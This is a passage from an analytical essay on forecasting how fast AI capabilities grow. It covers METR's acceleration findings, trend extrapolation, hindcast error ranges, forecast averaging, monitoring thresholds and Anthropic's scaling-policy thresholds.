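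Cotra therefore looks at what must be happening underneath. Capability grows through training compute and through better algorithms, and METR found that compute growth had not sped up. If c is the contribution of compute to the growth rate and m that of algorithms, then doubling the total requires algorithms to improve faster by a factor of

2 + c / m

which is 3 if the two contributed equally and 2.5 if compute contributed half as much. Allowing for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

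Algorithmic progress needs researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so progress is proportional to the square root of their product. If computing power stays fixed, making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much work. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the guess to about 10 times as much work. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

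That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people are poor judges of their own productivity and the calculation depends heavily on the square root. If experiments mattered twice as much as researchers' work, the same speed-up would take 8 to 27 times as much work, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. It is safer to conclude that, when compute growth is unchanged, AI must be multiplying researchers' work by much more than it multiplies progress.

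Forecasters revised their predictions within days of METR's assessment. The *AI 2027* group calculated that AI was already speeding up progress as much as it did five months later in their scenario (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, the group's most bullish member had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. By 10 November, all of them expected it to arrive during 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They were relying largely on METR's judgement of evidence they had not seen.

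Davidson updated strongly towards the view that AI may fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, because it is already better at research and is improving faster. He updated only moderately on whether progress would then keep accelerating without more computing power, which depends on the strength of the feedback loop.

Davidson's largest change concerns the link from better models to more research work, since a moderate rise in capability seems to have produced a great deal of extra work. He also considers the link from more work to greater research effort somewhat stronger. Progress has roughly doubled in pace without faster growth in computing power, which counts against some economists' view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent extra work from helping much. A shortage could still slow progress later, and some algorithms may only show their value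 in larger training runs. The last link, from effort to better models, looks slightly stronger because reinforcement learning made progress easier than expected. In a revised version of his analysis, Davidson adds that the recent speed-up may have come from better coding help, better research skills or something else.

A small difference in these links can determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. Suppose each step of progress makes the next one 15% harder. If AI's help also raises total research effort by 20% per step, the pace rises by about 4% per step and reaches 1.5 times its original level after ten steps. If a shortage of computing power limits the increase in effort to 10%, the pace falls by about 4% per step and drops to 0.64 times its original level after ten steps. The current growth rate is the right starting point in both cases, but a forecaster can predict whether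 it will rise or fall only by estimating the links.

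## How should a forecast of AI capabilities be built?

A forecaster should choose a measure that AI models are far from maxing out, extend its recent growth rate, and use hindcasts to judge how wrong the result could be. Arguments about causes should change the forecast only if they would have improved earlier forecasts or rest on a known change. The forecast also has to allow for a change in the growth rate, because the pace of AI progress has changed at least once since the start of 2024.

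### Choose a measure with room to grow

AI models can saturate a benchmark in little more than a year. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had also saturated by August 2026.

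Scores become uninformative well before they reach 100%. Under the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a gain in ability that raises a model's score from 50% to 73% on a set of equally hard questions would raise a score of 95% only to 98%. With 100 questions, the first increase is more than four standard errors and the second is less than one and a half.

A time horizon has no upper limit, but measuring a long one requires long tasks. If a forecaster expects a 16-hour horizon to grow tenfold in a year, testing that forecast will require tasks of around 160 hours. Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks in November, but they warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

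### State what persists

"The trend will continue" could mean several things unless the forecast gives the starting value, the growth rate and the years used to estimate that rate. A complete forecast would be "the time horizon will double every 3.6 months, as it has recently, starting from today's best model".

If the latest model's time horizon is 1.5 times the trend value, a forecast that starts from that model will be 1.5 times as high at every later date as one that starts from the trend line. For technology costs, Farmer and Lafond found it better to start from the latest value, because shocks to costs last. Much of the scatter in time horizons is measurement error, which doesn't carry over to later models, so it is safer to start from the fitted line or an average of several recent models.

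### Take the error range from hindcasts

Epoch AI's repeated hindcasts of AI progress are a good template. Epoch AI recorded errors at several horizons up to a year, but chose the six-month error as its main score in advance so that it could not later pick a horizon that favoured a particular curve. It interpolated between model releases so that periods with many releases would not count for more. It also checked whether dropping a small part of the data changed which curve performed best.

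A forecaster can turn such errors into a range by dividing each outcome by its forecast and sorting the ratios. With 20 hindcasts, dropping the two highest and two lowest ratios leaves an 80% range. If the remaining ratios run from 0.6 to 3, a forecast of 100 hours becomes a range of 60 to 300 hours.

This range is probably too narrow. Twenty 12-month hindcasts that start a month apart cover only 31 months, so they contain two non-overlapping years. They may also come from an unusually calm period. Rossi shows that forecasts of American economic growth by the Federal Reserve and by professional forecasters were roughly on target from 2003 to 2007, then badly underestimated the recession. An error range based on the earlier years would have been far too narrow for 2008.

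### Admit few causal adjustments

Forecasters should use a causal adjustment only if it improves hindcasts limited to what was known at the time. Epoch AI's separate trend line for reasoning models passed this test once a few such models existed. The early 2025 argument that reinforcement learning might cause a jump in time horizons had no record of improving hindcasts.

A known change whose effect is easy to calculate, like Japan's tax rise in 2014, can also justify an adjustment. For AI, a binding agreement to stop increasing training compute would be such a change. If compute supplied half of the growth, the agreement would lengthen a doubling time of 3.6 months to about 7.2 months, or more if it also limited experiments.

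Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for developers to coordinate on the pace of AI. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it would expect its own figures to shift if that happened. But a call for an agreement is more like President Nixon's plan to end oil imports than a tax already in law. It justifies giving some weight to slower growth, but not lowering the central forecast.

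### Average forecasts that make different mistakes

Averaging forecasts is one of the best-supported ways to improve accuracy. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and got a smaller mean squared error than either set alone. If two forecasts have independent errors, the best weights are inversely proportional to their mean squared errors. If their typical errors are 10 and 20, the better forecast gets 80% of the weight and the combination's typical error is 8.9.

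Equal weights would give 11.2 in that example, which is worse than using the better forecast alone. But forecasters rarely know which forecast is better, and estimating the weights adds errors. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) reviewed about 200 publications and found that a simple average often did as well as more elaborate combinations.

The M4 competition tested forecasting methods on 100,000 series, mostly from business and economics. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), in *The M4 Competition*, report that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations. One benchmark was the average of three versions of exponential smoothing, a method that gives recent values the most weight:

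| Method | Error ratio against a seasonally adjusted no-change forecast |
|---|---|
| No trend | 0.98 |
| Trend continues | 0.97 |
| Trend gradually fades | 0.91 |
| Average of the three | 0.90 |
| Competition winner | 0.82 |

The average was more accurate than any of the three forecasts it combined. The version with a fading trend also did clearly better than the one that extended the trend in full, although few of these series grew nearly as fast as AI capabilities.

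Averaging helps much less when the forecasts share their errors. If n forecasts have the same typical error s, and any two of them have errors with correlation ρ, the average has a typical error of

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

Averaging ten forecasts with independent errors cuts the typical error by 68%. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, averaging ten cuts it by only 9%, and averaging a thousand would cut it by 11%.

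Different forecasters can share the same error for decades. According to Rossi, both the Federal Reserve and professional forecasters predicted too little American inflation between 1970 and 1980, then too much for two decades. An average of their forecasts would also have been too low in the first period and too high in the second.

Averaging AI forecasts does not remove the error they share when they all extend the same trend. If every forecast assumes a doubling time of 7 months and the true figure is 3.6, all of them are too low by a factor of three after a year, and so is their average. Lifland and colleagues report that in November every member of the *AI 2027* group moved to an earlier date for automated AI research. Averaging the members' previous forecasts would not have avoided that revision. Before averaging, it therefore helps to write down the growth rate each forecast assumes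 and to include at least one forecast that does not extend the trend in time horizons.

### A 12-month forecast that allows for a break

Suppose a time horizon has been doubling every 3.6 months. Over the next year the pace may stay the same, fall back to the older doubling time of 7 months, or double. The growth factor is

2^(12 / doubling time in months)

which gives about 10, 3.3 and 100. Giving the current pace a weight of 60% and each alternative 20%, the median is 10 and the mean is

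0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 3.3 + 0.2 × 100 = about 27

Averaging the doubling times instead would be a mistake. Their weighted average of 3.9 months implies growth of 8.3 times, which is less than both the median and the mean growth.

These weights are illustrative. If breaks came every five years on average, the chance of one within a year would be about 18%, so a total of 40% assumes that the present is unusually unstable. One reason to think so is that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But Todd points out that Claude Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it is a much larger model and that Anthropic could not keep repeating the gain at the same rate.

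The median hardly depends on the exact weights, but the mean does:

| Weight on 7 / 3.6 / 1.8 months | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 20% / 60% / 20% | 10 | 27 |
| 30% / 60% / 10% | 10 | 17 |
| 10% / 60% / 30% | 10 | 37 |
| 55% / 40% / 5% | 3.3 | 11 |
| 10% / 35% / 55% | 100 | 60 |

The median changes only when the slow or fast case has more than half the weight. Each percentage point of weight moved from the current pace to the fast case adds about 0.9 to the mean. The mean is also sensitive to the fast case's doubling time, and would be 58 if that were 1.5 months instead of 1.8.

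The date of the break also affects the forecast. The calculation assumes that any change of pace happens immediately. If it happened after six months, growth would be 5.7 times in the slow case and 32 times in the fast case. The median would still be 10, but the mean would fall to about 14.

Each case also needs its own error range. With a typical error of a factor of two, the median stays at about 10, the mean rises to 34, and the 80% range runs from about 3 to 100. The forecaster should estimate that error from hindcasts within periods of steady growth. Hindcasts that span a break already include its effect, so using them would count breaks twice.

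The median suits someone who loses equally by guessing too high or too low, while the mean suits someone budgeting for costs that rise in proportion to the measure. For example, a regulator might pay experts by the hour to attempt a fixed number of tasks, each as long as the time horizon. Its expected bill next year would be 34 times this year's, though the actual bill would most likely be much smaller.

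Neither figure is right for safety preparations if too little costs far more than too much. If each unit of shortfall costs c times as much as each unit of excess, the cheapest plan on average prepares for the percentile

c / (1 + c)

That is the 80th percentile, or growth of about 38 times, when c is 4, and the 90th percentile, or growth of about 100 times, when c is 9. A company deciding how secure its systems should be next year might reasonably plan for the higher figure while expecting the lower one.

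### A monitoring rule

The same three cases predict growth by factors of 1.8, 3.2 and 10 after six months, so the forecaster can compare them with results during the year. The halfway points on a logarithmic scale, 2.4 and 5.7, can serve as thresholds. The forecaster should publish both before the first new reading arrives, because a threshold chosen afterwards can make almost any result look like a break, or like nothing unusual.

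If a reading has a typical error of a factor of 1.4, it will exceed the upper threshold about 5% of the time when growth continues at the current pace, and fall short of it equally often when growth is fast. With an error of a factor of two, each mistake happens about 20% of the time. A slowdown is harder to recognise because the slow case is closer to the current pace, and a forecaster will confuse those two about 20% of the time even with the smaller error.

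Using several measures makes the rule more reliable. If three measures each have a 5% chance of either mistake, and the errors are independent, requiring two of the three to cross their thresholds cuts both chances to 0.7%. The benefit will be smaller in practice, since time horizons and capability indices both rely heavily on programming. A better set would also include pretraining loss and performance on some work that people have to judge. Anthropic's proposed measures could supplement these: the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. The first could rise before capability scores do.

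After an alarm, the forecaster should first check the measure itself. If its designers have added tasks or changed the scoring, they should retest some old models. Suppose an old model's horizon rises from 5 to 6.5 hours on the new version. A new model's 13 hours then correspond to about 10 hours on the old scale, if the revision affects both models by the same proportion. The forecaster should also try other reasonable methods of analysing the data, since METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration depended heavily on the method.

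One measure crossing its threshold might lead only to this check and more frequent testing. Two could trigger a response that is easy to undo, such as more logging of what AI agents do, an outside review or a delay to one release. The response should end on a fixed date unless the measures still justify it. A benchmark that has reached its ceiling cannot show that progress has slowed, so it should not count as a reason to end the response.

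### Waiting for proof or acting on expectation

A forecasting rule that requires statistical proof of a change will respond to it late. If the pace of progress doubles today, then six months from now the average growth rate over the previous 12 months will be only 1.5 times the old rate, and it will take a year to reach twice the old rate. The tests described earlier can detect a change sooner, but they still need months of data.

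Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows earlier action, because the company only has to "observe or expect" the doubling of pace that meets its threshold. The baseline is either the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI help or the fastest rate it has seen without that help over at least three generations of models, whichever is faster. In the policy's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that the threshold refers to AI capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough to meet it.

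Anthropic's securities filings show why a forecast might need to include expectations. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic warned in its October filing that it might recognise an acceleration only after it had occurred. A week later, it added that this had already happened. The day before announcing that it had met the threshold, the company said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it, though it called that assessment uncertain.

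Outsiders can't easily check an expectation. As Zinner notes, the filing that announced the decision does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR's staff saw some of the company's forecasts, but redactions kept METR from publishing them. A company that wanted to avoid the threshold could lower its expectations. It would be better to publish a forecast that can turn out wrong, with a measure, a value, a date and a probability, and let an outside group score it.

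A more expensive response to signs of faster AI progress should require stronger evidence. Suppose extra logging costs 1 unit a month and would prevent a loss of 10 units a month if progress has accelerated. The logging is worthwhile if the chance of acceleration is above 10%. A pause in training that costs 8 units a month and prevents the same loss is worthwhile only if the chance is above 80%. A 20% chance therefore justifies the logging but not the pause. If the possible loss were 100 units a month, a 20% chance would justify either.

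Anthropic has already acted on uncertainty in this way. In February it reported that ruling out an earlier research threshold was becoming harder and more subjective. It had already committed to writing a report on sabotage risks for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it did not wait for a clear answer. In its current policy, it also suggests that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, may be sensible.

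Some precautions take so long that they have to start before there is proof they are needed. If better protection against model theft takes nine months to build, a company has to decide whether to start based on a forecast of what models will be able to do by then. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, their time horizon would be nearly six times as long. If the company waited for proof, a model could be stolen in the meantime, and the company couldn't recover it.
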